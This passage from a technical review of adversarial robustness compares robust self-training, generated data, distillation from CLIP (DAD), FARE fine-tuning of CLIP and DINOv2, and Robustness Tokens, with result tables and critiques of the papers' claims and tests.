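A perfect labeller would have supplied the true labels, so these small differences are the most that a more accurate labeller could have added. It could add more on tasks where standard classifiers make many mistakes, such as Agarwal and colleagues' 65-class dataset.

The labels still matter. In the CIFAR-10 table above, one student was trained on the same 500,000 extra images but used only the consistency term on them, with no pseudo-labels. It was six points less robust than the student with pseudo-labels and only 1.1 points better than the published TRADES network. The student seems to need fixed labels that are usually right, though they don't have to be perfect.

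That control also bears on why TRADES-U, which uses the student's own clean output as its reference, can train poorly. Carmon and colleagues tried blocking the gradient through this output in a smaller network, and the final accuracy did not change. This suggests that the problem is the changing reference rather than the extra gradient. Uesato and colleagues, however, found that without either a blocked gradient or fixed labels, their network learned to give equal probability to every class on the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy was close to chance.

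A hard label also passes on much less of the teacher's knowledge than a soft label. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most about 3.3 bits, while a soft label contains nine independent probabilities. The hard label for the cat photograph in the first section would be the same if the teacher had given cat 51% and dog 49%. Hinton and colleagues' student could not have learned to recognise 3s, which it never saw in training, from correct hard labels for other digits.

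If teachers supply only class labels, any two that choose the same class for every image provide identical training data, whatever their size or confidence. The success of robust self-training is good evidence that a non-robust model can label images for a robust student, but it is not evidence that the rest of a large model's knowledge improves the student's robustness.

### From web images to generated ones

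*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) uses images from a generative model instead of web images. The generator and a non-robust classifier are trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The generator produces images without being given a class, and the classifier labels them. The student then trains adversarially on the original and generated images.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also uses a standard CIFAR-10 classifier as the labeller and gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generated images to help: the classifier is accurate enough, the generator is unlikely to produce images that are adversarial for the classifier, and the generator produces realistic images often enough. The labeller can be easy to attack because nobody chooses the generated images to fool it. Its weakness matters only when the generator produces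 an adversarial image by chance, which is unlikely under the second condition.

Wang and colleagues mostly removed the classifier from this process. Their diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in a series of steps, takes a class as input, and that class becomes the image's label. For sets of one million images, they still used a standard WideResNet-28-10 to score five million candidates, then kept the top-scoring fifth in each class. They did not filter larger sets, including the 50 million images used for their best CIFAR-10 result.

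*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) followed the same training recipe with more images and a larger network, and set what was then the record for CIFAR-10. Its labels presumably came from the generator too. All three results below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Source | Generated images | Source of labels | Student | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
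|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 100 million | Standard classifier | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | Class given to the generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | Probably the class given to the generator | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest scores here therefore don't seem to depend on a classifier's labels. The improvement from 66.11% to 70.69% probably comes more from better images than from better labels. Wang and colleagues compared generators with and without a class input, using one million images and a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy was 63.35% with the class input and 62.45% without it. The generator with a class input also made slightly more realistic images, so the labels account for at most part of the 0.9-point difference. When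 they cut the number of generation steps from 20 to 5, which made the images much less realistic, robust accuracy fell to 57.78%.

With the length of training held constant, more generated images helped only up to a point. The best accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack was 58.85% with 100,000 images, 62.76% with 500,000 and 64.53% with 50 million. Longer training with larger batches raised it to 67.31% with 20 million images, so the plateau came partly from too little training.

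At this level, some of the remaining label errors come from the attack itself. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, and concluded that 727 of these, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed the original class. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also obscure the original class. If so, even a perfect label for the clean image may be wrong for its attacked version.

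Bartoldson and colleagues leave ImageNet to future work. The closest test by Wang and colleagues uses TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset made from ImageNet, and shows a clear benefit from knowledge outside the student's training set. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet. The outside knowledge reached the student through the generated images, and no classifier acted as its teacher.

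## Distilling CLIP into smaller ImageNet models

Most of the teachers discussed so far were trained on the same dataset as their students. CLIP was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images and captions, so it could give a student information that the student's training set lacks. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), Zhou and colleagues (a different group from Zhou and Pei) use CLIP to teach smaller networks on ImageNet, with a method they call Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD).

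DAD uses adversarial examples to improve robustness to distribution shift, which is accuracy on images that differ naturally from the training set, such as sketches of objects the student has seen only in photographs. It isn't designed to defend against attacks. The paper calls CLIP a robust teacher in the distribution-shift sense, but CLIP is easy to attack, so this report treats it as non-robust.

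### How DAD makes its extra images

The main teacher is a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, whose weights stay fixed. For each training image x with true class y, the procedure is:

1. Compute how CLIP's loss changes with each pixel, and take one step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Pass the altered image through a VQGAN, an image model that rebuilds pictures from a finite set of pieces. Call the result x̂.
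3. Keep x̂ only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.
4. Train the student to match CLIP's output on both x and x̂.

With q for CLIP's output, p for the student's, and any weights left out, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat x),q(\hat x)\big).$$

The first term trains the student on the true label, the second is ordinary distillation on the clean image, and the third is distillation on the new image.

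The VQGAN step comes from Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), DAD's main baseline, which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. The VQGAN replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which has 16,384 entries in DAT's main version, and a decoder generates a new image from those entries. A pixel change disappears if it is too small to change which entry is nearest. Otherwise, the decoder generates a different but fairly realistic patch.

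Mao and colleagues measured this realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Their discretised adversarial examples scored 14.65, while ordinary pixel-level ones scored 65.18. DAT sets no limit on how much a pixel's value can change, so the changes can far exceed a budget such as 8/255.

DAD attacks a fixed teacher, so it can make its images once and reuse them, whereas DAT attacks the network being trained and has to make new images at every step. For a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, Zhou and colleagues report that DAD takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, compared with 3.5 times for DAT and 11 times for adversarial training with ten attack steps. The figure for DAD reflects its larger training set and apparently excludes the initial pass through CLIP and the VQGAN, which probably adds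 little compute relative to 100 epochs of training.

This saving is a drawback if the goal is to resist attacks. The inequality in the first section concerns images chosen to fool the student, but DAD trains the student to match CLIP on images chosen to raise CLIP's loss. As the student's weights change, the training never searches for images that fool the student.

### Accuracy on shifted images

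Zhou and colleagues trained their students on ImageNet and tested them on several variants of it. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-Rendition contains cartoons, graphics and other artistic versions of the objects. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The ViT-B/16 rows from "standard" down use the same ordinary data augmentation, such as mixing images and changing their brightness. Pyramid AT is an earlier form of adversarial training for vision transformers.

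| Network and training | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (teacher) | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| ViT-B/16, Pyramid AT | 81.7% | 47.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| ViT-B/16, DAT | 81.5% | 47.3% | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B/16, DAD | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| ViT-B/16, DAT and DAD | 81.9% | 53.2% | 39.3% | 28.2% |
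| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, DAT | 76.5% | 42.0% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, DAD | 75.7% | 51.6% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-50, DAT and DAD | 77.8% | 47.7% | 33.3% | 6.1% |

DAD's ViT-B/16 beats DAT's by 17.8 points on Rendition and 11.3 on Sketch. (The paper's introduction assigns these two gains to the wrong datasets.) Pyramid AT was slightly better than DAT on both, but the gains over the best earlier result are still large, at 17.4 and 9.3 points. DAD's ResNet-50 also beats DAT's by about 9 points on each dataset.

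The student presumably trained on few drawings, since ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but CLIP trained on plenty of artwork from the web, and distillation can transfer some of what it learned.

The student also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and weather effects to photographs. Its score is the average error relative to a reference network, so lower is better. CLIP scores 60.2, which is worse than the standard ViT-B/16's 54.5. DAD improves the ViT-B/16's score only to 53.2, while DAT, which doesn't use CLIP, reaches 44.7. With the ResNet-50, DAD does better than DAT, scoring 67.4 against 74.2.

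For students trained only on ImageNet, the results for DAD alone don't support the abstract's claim of strong gains in clean accuracy as well. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points with the ViT-B/16 and 0.4 with the ResNet-50. It rose when the student trained on DAT's images as well as DAD's, but much of the improvement on drawings was lost. A ViT-B/16 that had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K gained clean accuracy from DAD, from 77.5% to 79.8%, though DAT raised it to 83.1%.

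### Separating the teacher from the images

DAD changes both the student's training images and its targets, and each change contributed roughly half of the accuracy gain on Rendition and Sketch. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by training a ViT-B/16 on DAD's images without the distillation terms. The images alone raised accuracy from 39.5% to 51.7% on Rendition and from 29.2% to 36.9% on Sketch. Adding the distillation terms raised it to 65.1% on Rendition and 46.1% on Sketch.

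Much of the half of the gain that comes from the images may be due to the VQGAN rather than CLIP. DAT generates its images with the same kind of codebook but without CLIP, and training on them gave 47.3% accuracy on Rendition and 34.8% on Sketch. By this comparison, attacking CLIP instead of the student added only 4.4 and 2.1 points. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) also supports this explanation. When a vision transformer received only VQGAN codes as input, its accuracy rose from 38.15% to 48.82% on Rendition and from 28.60% to 39.10% on Sketch, without a teacher or an attack.

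The distillation half of the work relies on CLIP as the teacher. Distillation on clean images alone transfers some robustness to distribution shift, even to a ResNet-34 about 13.7 times smaller than the teacher. A ViT-B/16 student trained this way reached 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition, 34.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and 78.6% on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues also compared DAD's loss with those of ARD and RSLAD, using DAD's images and the CLIP teacher for all three. ARD and RSLAD train the student's output on the altered image x̂ to match CLIP's output on the original x, while DAD uses CLIP's output on x̂ itself. On Rendition, ARD reached 55.6% and RSLAD 55.9%, both more than nine points below DAD. The student therefore did better on drawings when the target let its output change with the image, whereas resisting attacks requires the output to stay nearly the same.

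The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. In these experiments, all the students with a teacher trained with DAD:

| Student | Teacher | ImageNet | Rendition | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 36.1% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 trained with DAT | 80.4% | 40.4% | 29.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 76.4% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.7% | 51.6% | 35.8% |
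| ResNet-34 | None | 66.5% | 32.4% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ViT-B/16 trained with DAT | 69.2% | 38.7% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 65.4% | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.6% | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The teacher trained on ImageNet gave students the best clean accuracy, and the larger CLIP model gave them the best accuracy on drawings. With that CLIP teacher, the ResNet-34 lost 2.9 points of clean accuracy and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, lost 4.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute the ResNet-34's loss to the difference in capacity between teacher and student.

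Varied training data doesn't seem to be enough to make a good teacher. Both CLIP models come from the same project, but a ViT-B/16 student scored 48.7% on Rendition with the ResNet-101 teacher and 65.1% with the ViT-L/14 teacher.

### Results under attack

An appendix to the paper reports that every DAD student scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, so the students may have some resistance to smaller perturbations, but the result doesn't support a claim that they are robust to worst-case perturbations.

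A simplified calculation shows why a model can make large gains on shifted images and still have zero robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights of equal size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score grows with the square root of the number of values. An attacker chooses the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way, and the total change grows in proportion to the number of values. The attack therefore changes the score by about √150,528, or 388, times as much as random noise of the same size per pixel.

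Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is an average over a fixed set of sketches, which is the same for every model and was not made by following any network's gradient. Robust accuracy instead depends on the worst image that a new search for each model can find around each input.

Pretrained models show the same contrast before any distillation. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. The small version withstood blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion, but a plain PGD attack severely degraded its performance on every measure.

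Resistance to attack can also rise without much improvement on shifted images. Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on a ViT-B/16, including AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve clean accuracy. AdvProp raised accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method from 44.32% to 72.38%, but accuracy on Sketch rose by only 2.5 points and accuracy on ImageNet-A fell slightly. A single-step attack is weak, and gradient masking may account for part of the 72.38%.

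Mao and colleagues also found that DAT improved accuracy under AutoAttack. Unlike DAD, DAT attacks the network it is training, which may explain the difference, though the two papers may have used different budgets.

### What the theory can establish

Zhou and colleagues support their choice of teacher with an argument about the Wasserstein distance between distributions of images, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. They first argue that adversarial training on discretised images is equivalent to ordinary training on a distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the original.

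Their main lemma then compares two models. Let 𝒫₁ be the set of distributions that the first model learned from, here CLIP, and let A₁ be the distribution of the augmented images made with it. Let 𝒫₂ and A₂ be the same for the second model, here the student. For a fixed test distribution P′, and assuming that the two sets share at least one distribution, the lemma has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|w(A_1,P')-w(A_2,P')\big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_1}w(P,P')+\sup_{P\in\mathcal P_2}w(P,P')\Big].$$

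The paper concludes that more varied training data for the teacher makes a robust student more likely, and that the benefit is more likely when the test images are far from the student's training data.

Neither conclusion follows. The left side is an absolute difference, so it is the same whichever model is better. If CLIP's images are at distance 2 from the test images and the student's are at distance 5, the difference is 3, and it is still 3 if the distances are reversed. Swapping the two models also leaves the right side unchanged.

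The right side is only an upper limit, and more varied training data can only raise it or leave it unchanged, because the supremum depends on the training distribution farthest from the test images. For example, adding satellite photographs to CLIP's training data might raise the limit for a test on sketches, but it would not bring CLIP's images closer to sketches. A higher limit allows a larger difference in either direction but doesn't guarantee one. Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that more varied data could lead to "greater variations in performance".

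The limit is also very loose. The difference between two distances can't exceed their sum, so the inequality holds automatically if each set of augmented images is at most twice as far from the test images as the farthest distribution its model learned from. Even a tight limit would apply only to distances between sets of images, which the lemma doesn't connect to the student's accuracy.

In the experiments, CLIP helped most on drawings, where it is very accurate. It helped the ViT-B/16 little on noise and blur, where CLIP is less accurate. Corrupted images also differ from the student's training data, so the size of that difference alone would not have predicted these results. At least among these teachers, a teacher's own accuracy on the shifted images seems more useful to check.

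### Later work on small students

Researchers still often test distilled CLIP models under distribution shift. *CLIP-RD* (2026), which distils CLIP into a smaller CLIP, reports gains of 1.1 to 2.0 points over an earlier method on ImageNet variants and fewer errors on corrupted images. Published tests of small CLIP or DINOv2 students under strong attacks seem rare.

One of the closest experiments is an ablation in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), which distils one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, into another, ViT-B/32, using only clean images. The paper concludes that the student is not robust unless distillation includes attacked images, which agrees with Goldblum and colleagues' early result. The student needs less compute to run because it divides the image into larger patches, but it is not a much smaller network.

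Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, report what looks like an exception. Their teacher is an ordinary diffusion model that generates images of a given class, and their students never train on attacked images. For some of the training images, their method, CaDistill, removes the parts of the diffusion model's internal code that change an image's appearance but not its class, which produces simplified images. The student learns to place each training image near the simplified images of its class and to copy the structure of the teacher's features for them.

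On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way kept 21.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 15.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and both had 75.9% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 33.4% to 47.9%. But Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20, so an attack that leaves an undefended network with 33.4% is a much weaker test. These figures can't be compared with results at 8/255, but they suggest that CaDistill makes networks somewhat harder to fool with small changes or weak attacks.

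Copying the teacher's raw features also did not help the ResNet-50, which scored 15.7% under PGD. Xu and colleagues got most of the gain by using the full training method with ordinary class-guided images from the diffusion model, which gave 20.8%. Removing the irrelevant parts of the code added about one more percentage point.

Results are stronger when the student trains on attacks against itself. In *ProFeAT* (2024), the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 pretrained on CIFAR-100 without labels, with 70.85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Students adversarially trained with this teacher reached robust accuracies of about 23 to 25%. Adding a projection layer, a small extra network between the features and the distillation loss, raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51% while lowering robust accuracy by only about half a point. The students therefore gained robustness even though the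 teacher had none, but this teacher was neither large nor trained on outside data.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) combines adversarial training with large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2. It makes these models robust by fine-tuning copies of the same size, so it doesn't have to fit a large teacher's knowledge into a small student.

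## The original model's features as the target

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* applied a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to CLIP and DINOv2. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) designed FARE in *Robust CLIP* for CLIP's image encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector (its embedding). The teacher is the original encoder with its weights fixed, and the student is a copy trained to produce the same embedding for an attacked image as the teacher produces for the clean one. Training therefore needs no labels, class names or captions.

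Write φ₀ for the original encoder and φ for the student. The loss on one image is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\varphi(x')-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD finds x' by attacking the student. The clean image also lies within the perturbation budget, so a student with zero loss would exactly reproduce the original model's embedding of that image.

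Schlarmann and colleagues wanted to preserve the whole embedding because other systems depend on it. The earlier method TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) fine-tunes the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet images correctly, using CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. This can distort information in the embedding that isn't needed to tell those classes apart. TeCoA also scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image and text embeddings, which ignores their lengths, so training can freely change the length of the image embedding. Systems that use the raw embedding may then stop working well. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also describes FARE as a remedy for TeCoA's overfitting.

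### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose someone has already trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings, with weights w. If the student's embedding of the attacked image is within distance r of the original's clean embedding, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|w\cdot\varphi(x')-w\cdot\varphi_0(x)\big|\le\|w\|_2\,\big\|\varphi(x')-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2\le r\,\|w\|_2.$$

To compare two classes, let w be the difference between their weight vectors. The score is then the first class's lead over the second, and an attack can't reverse the decision if the original lead is larger than r‖w‖. This holds for any linear classifier, including one that the people training the encoder have never seen.

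Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distances on 500 ImageNet validation images, using a 100-step attack at 4/255.

| Encoder | Mean squared distance, clean | Mean squared distance, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

For an image at FARE's average of 81.9, r is about 9.05. If ‖w‖ is 0.5, an attack can reduce the lead by at most about 4.5, so a lead of 6 shrinks to no less than 1.5. With the original encoder, r is about 30.1 and the limit is about 15, so the same lead could disappear. The weights and the lead are invented for this example. The distances are averages found by a search, so some images will be further from their targets.

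CLIP's own method of classifying images, zero-shot classification, compares embeddings by angle, so it needs a different bound. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that each class's cosine score changes by at most 2r/‖φ₀(x)‖. If the embedding had length 100, an r of 9.05 would allow each score to move by up to 0.18. The top class's lead over another class could then shrink by 0.36, which is a lot for scores between −1 and 1. The theorem explains why matching embeddings should help, but tests under attack are needed to measure how much robustness it gives.

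### Zero-shot classification

The main experiments use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Training started from OpenAI's original weights, according to the model card on Hugging Face. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet for two epochs without its labels. They used 10 PGD steps of size 1/255 per image and trained separate students at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

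They tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, attacking 1,000 images from each. The TeCoA encoders had the same training settings.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
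| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Using a teacher with no robust accuracy, FARE trains a student that reaches 32.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 on datasets it never trained on. The student's clean accuracy is 12 points lower than the teacher's. TeCoA, which trains with ImageNet labels, does better on ImageNet, but FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's on other datasets.

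One of the 13 datasets in the averages, PCAM, has only two classes of medical image. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets, which is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, its average lead over the matching TeCoA encoder falls from 0.5 points to less than 0.1 against attacks at 4/255, but stays above three points at 2/255.

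FARE also preserves some abilities much better than others. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with training at 2/255 and to 18.3% at 4/255. FARE trains the student to match the original model's embeddings only on ImageNet images, which are mostly ordinary photographs, so the match may be worse on images that look very different. Since FARE needs no labels, adding unlabelled satellite images might help, but Schlarmann and colleagues trained only on ImageNet for a fair comparison with TeCoA.

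### Vision-language models that reuse the encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which can describe images and answer questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in both systems without retraining the rest. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO, a captioning dataset, and VQAv2, a question-answering dataset. The caption score (CIDEr) measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The attacks used 500 images per dataset.

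| Encoder | COCO score, clean | COCO score, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE keeps much more of LLaVA's clean performance than TeCoA does, and the two are about equally robust on VQAv2. With OpenFlamingo, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowered the average clean score over four tasks from 53.0 to 47.5 and raised the average score under attacks of size 4/255 from 0.4 to 14.3.

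The linear bound doesn't explain these results, because FARE's loss covers only one summary vector at the end of the encoder, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all parts of the image from the second-to-last layer. The evidence that the protection extends to the rest of the encoder's output is therefore empirical. Schlarmann and colleagues tried training on all the vectors in early experiments and saw no improvement.

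Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. The attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at both 2/255 and 4/255 with the original encoder, but never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps at 2/255, the success rate against the original encoder was 59.3%. LLaVA also complied with fewer harmful requests accompanied by an attacked image when it used the FARE encoder, but they call that test preliminary because such attacks are still improving.

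### DINO and DINOv2

FARE needs only an image encoder, so it also works for models without a text encoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* applied it to DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO, again on ImageNet at 4/255, and tested whether the encoders judge similarity as people do. In each test, the encoder has to decide which of two images is more like a reference image, and the correct answer is the one people chose. The attack changes the reference image within 4/255. These are the results on NIGHTS, a set of such comparisons between synthetic images:

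| Encoder | Original, clean | FARE, clean | Original, attacked | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 1.1% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 71.5% |

Clean accuracy rose for every encoder, even though the method trains the student to copy its teacher. A perfect copy would have scored the same as the original, so the improvement must come from the ways the student's embedding differs from its target. The paper suggests that adversarial training suppresses details that people don't notice. This explanation also fits the results for TeCoA, which has no feature target and raised the CLIP ViT-B/16's clean accuracy even further, to 91.9%.

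The benefit doesn't extend to every task. FARE lowered the same CLIP encoder's average zero-shot accuracy from 71.7% to 56.6%. When DINO was used to find other photographs of the same Paris landmark, its mean average precision fell from 63.5 to 57.5 on clean images but rose from 4.8 to 54.0 under attack.

Robustness is also weaker on BAPPS, which compares small distorted image patches. DINO's accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 23.7%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper checked its attack on NIGHTS with a FARE-trained CLIP that uses a convolutional encoder. Increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps left robust accuracy at 74.3%, and Square Attack found no further failures. The paper reports no such checks for the DINO models.

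### Robustness Tokens

A vision transformer such as DINOv2 cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a vector called a token. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten extra tokens to DINOv2's input and trains only those. The student therefore has the same weights as the original network and differs only in its slightly longer input.

Let f be the original network, r the extra tokens and x* an attacked version of x. Training maximises

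$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x^*]),f(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, and the second pulls the features of attacked images back to the clean ones. The tokens stop improving within 200 steps of eight ImageNet images each, or 1,600 images in total.

The training attack is a 30-step PGD at 8/255 that makes the features of x* as different as possible from those of x. Pulfer and colleagues also require a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels, which limits the root-mean-square change per pixel value to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The attack therefore can't use the full 8/255 on most pixels.

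For classification, they trained a linear layer on the features and attacked its predictions. These are the ImageNet results for the four sizes of DINOv2:

| Size | Clean, original | Clean, with tokens | PGD, original | PGD, with tokens | AutoAttack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
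| Giant | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 63.1% | Not reported |

These numbers don't measure robust accuracy in the sense used for FARE, because the attacks target the original network *without* the tokens. For the network in use, they are transferred attacks. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box because they assume that the attacker knows everything except the tokens, which the defender keeps secret.

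Transferred attacks can be far weaker than direct ones. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Its caption score was 105.3 on images attacked using the original encoder, about the same as on clean images, but 40.9 when they attacked the FARE version directly. The token results are also for transferred attacks.

Pulfer and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the original network too, so the results don't show how the models would do against an attack that takes the tokens into account. Accuracy with tokens was two to four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

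Like the tests, training never searches for images that fool the student. It uses images that fool the teacher, as DAD does. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that, because training is so quick, an attacker could train a similar set of tokens and use them to build a better attack. They leave open how closely an attacker could guess the defender's tokens. A more basic test would give the attacker the defender's actual tokens. Without that test, there is little reason to think the tokens would stop an attacker who had them.

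### What the target preserves

Training a student to match the original model's features preserves the original's mistakes along with its knowledge. On ImageNet, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 has 74.2% clean accuracy, just below the original's 74.9%, while TeCoA, which trains on the labels, reaches 80.2%. On PCAM, the original's accuracy is 52.0%, barely above chance, so the student has little to preserve from its embeddings for that task.

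Schlarmann and colleagues also show an image for which LLaVA's output mentions a knife that isn't there, with both the original encoder and FARE. FARE may have copied this error from the original, but LLaVA also makes it with TeCoA, so the example doesn't establish where the error came from. A better test would count how often the student repeats the original's specific wrong answers on clean images, compared with a student trained on labels.

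The squared distance also weights every direction in the embedding equally, so a student may use capacity to keep a detail stable under attack even if no later task uses it. This drawback comes from not knowing the later tasks in advance. Someone who needs only a fixed set of classes could use targets made from class probabilities, which don't reflect changes irrelevant to those classes.

### Why these experiments can't isolate teacher size

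Larger models do better in both sets of experiments. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, with FARE at 4/255. Its average zero-shot accuracy was 48.6% on clean images and 21.9% at 4/255, compared with 61.1% and 32.4% for ViT-L/14. But ViT-L/14 had both a larger teacher and a larger student, so it could have done better because the targets were more accurate or because the student had more capacity to keep its embeddings stable. Going by Mądry and colleagues' results on capacity, a larger student would do somewhat better even if the targets were equally good.

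With Robustness Tokens, the attacks target the original model, so the network under attack changes too. Classification accuracy under PGD doubles from the small model to the giant one, but labeling every pixel of an image showed no similar increase, with scores under attack of 24.6, 23.4, 21.2 and 23.3 from smallest to largest. Pulfer and colleagues suspect that attacks on the larger models work partly by disrupting a few unusually large internal values, which the tokens restore. If so, the classification trend may reflect how those attacks work more than the quality of a large model's features.

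The similarity tests seem to show the reverse. FARE's CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 87.2% on clean NIGHTS images and 65.4% under attack, both lower than the smaller ViT-B/16. But the two encoders were pretrained on different data, and the larger one was already worse before FARE.

To isolate the effect of the teacher's size, an experiment would have to keep the student fixed and change only the teacher. FARE's loss allows this if both encoders produce vectors of the same length or an extra layer converts one length to the other. But the student could no longer start as a copy of every teacher, so it would first have to learn to reproduce each one's clean embeddings, and two epochs on ImageNet would probably not be enough.

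## The original CLIP's predictions as a guide during fine-tuning

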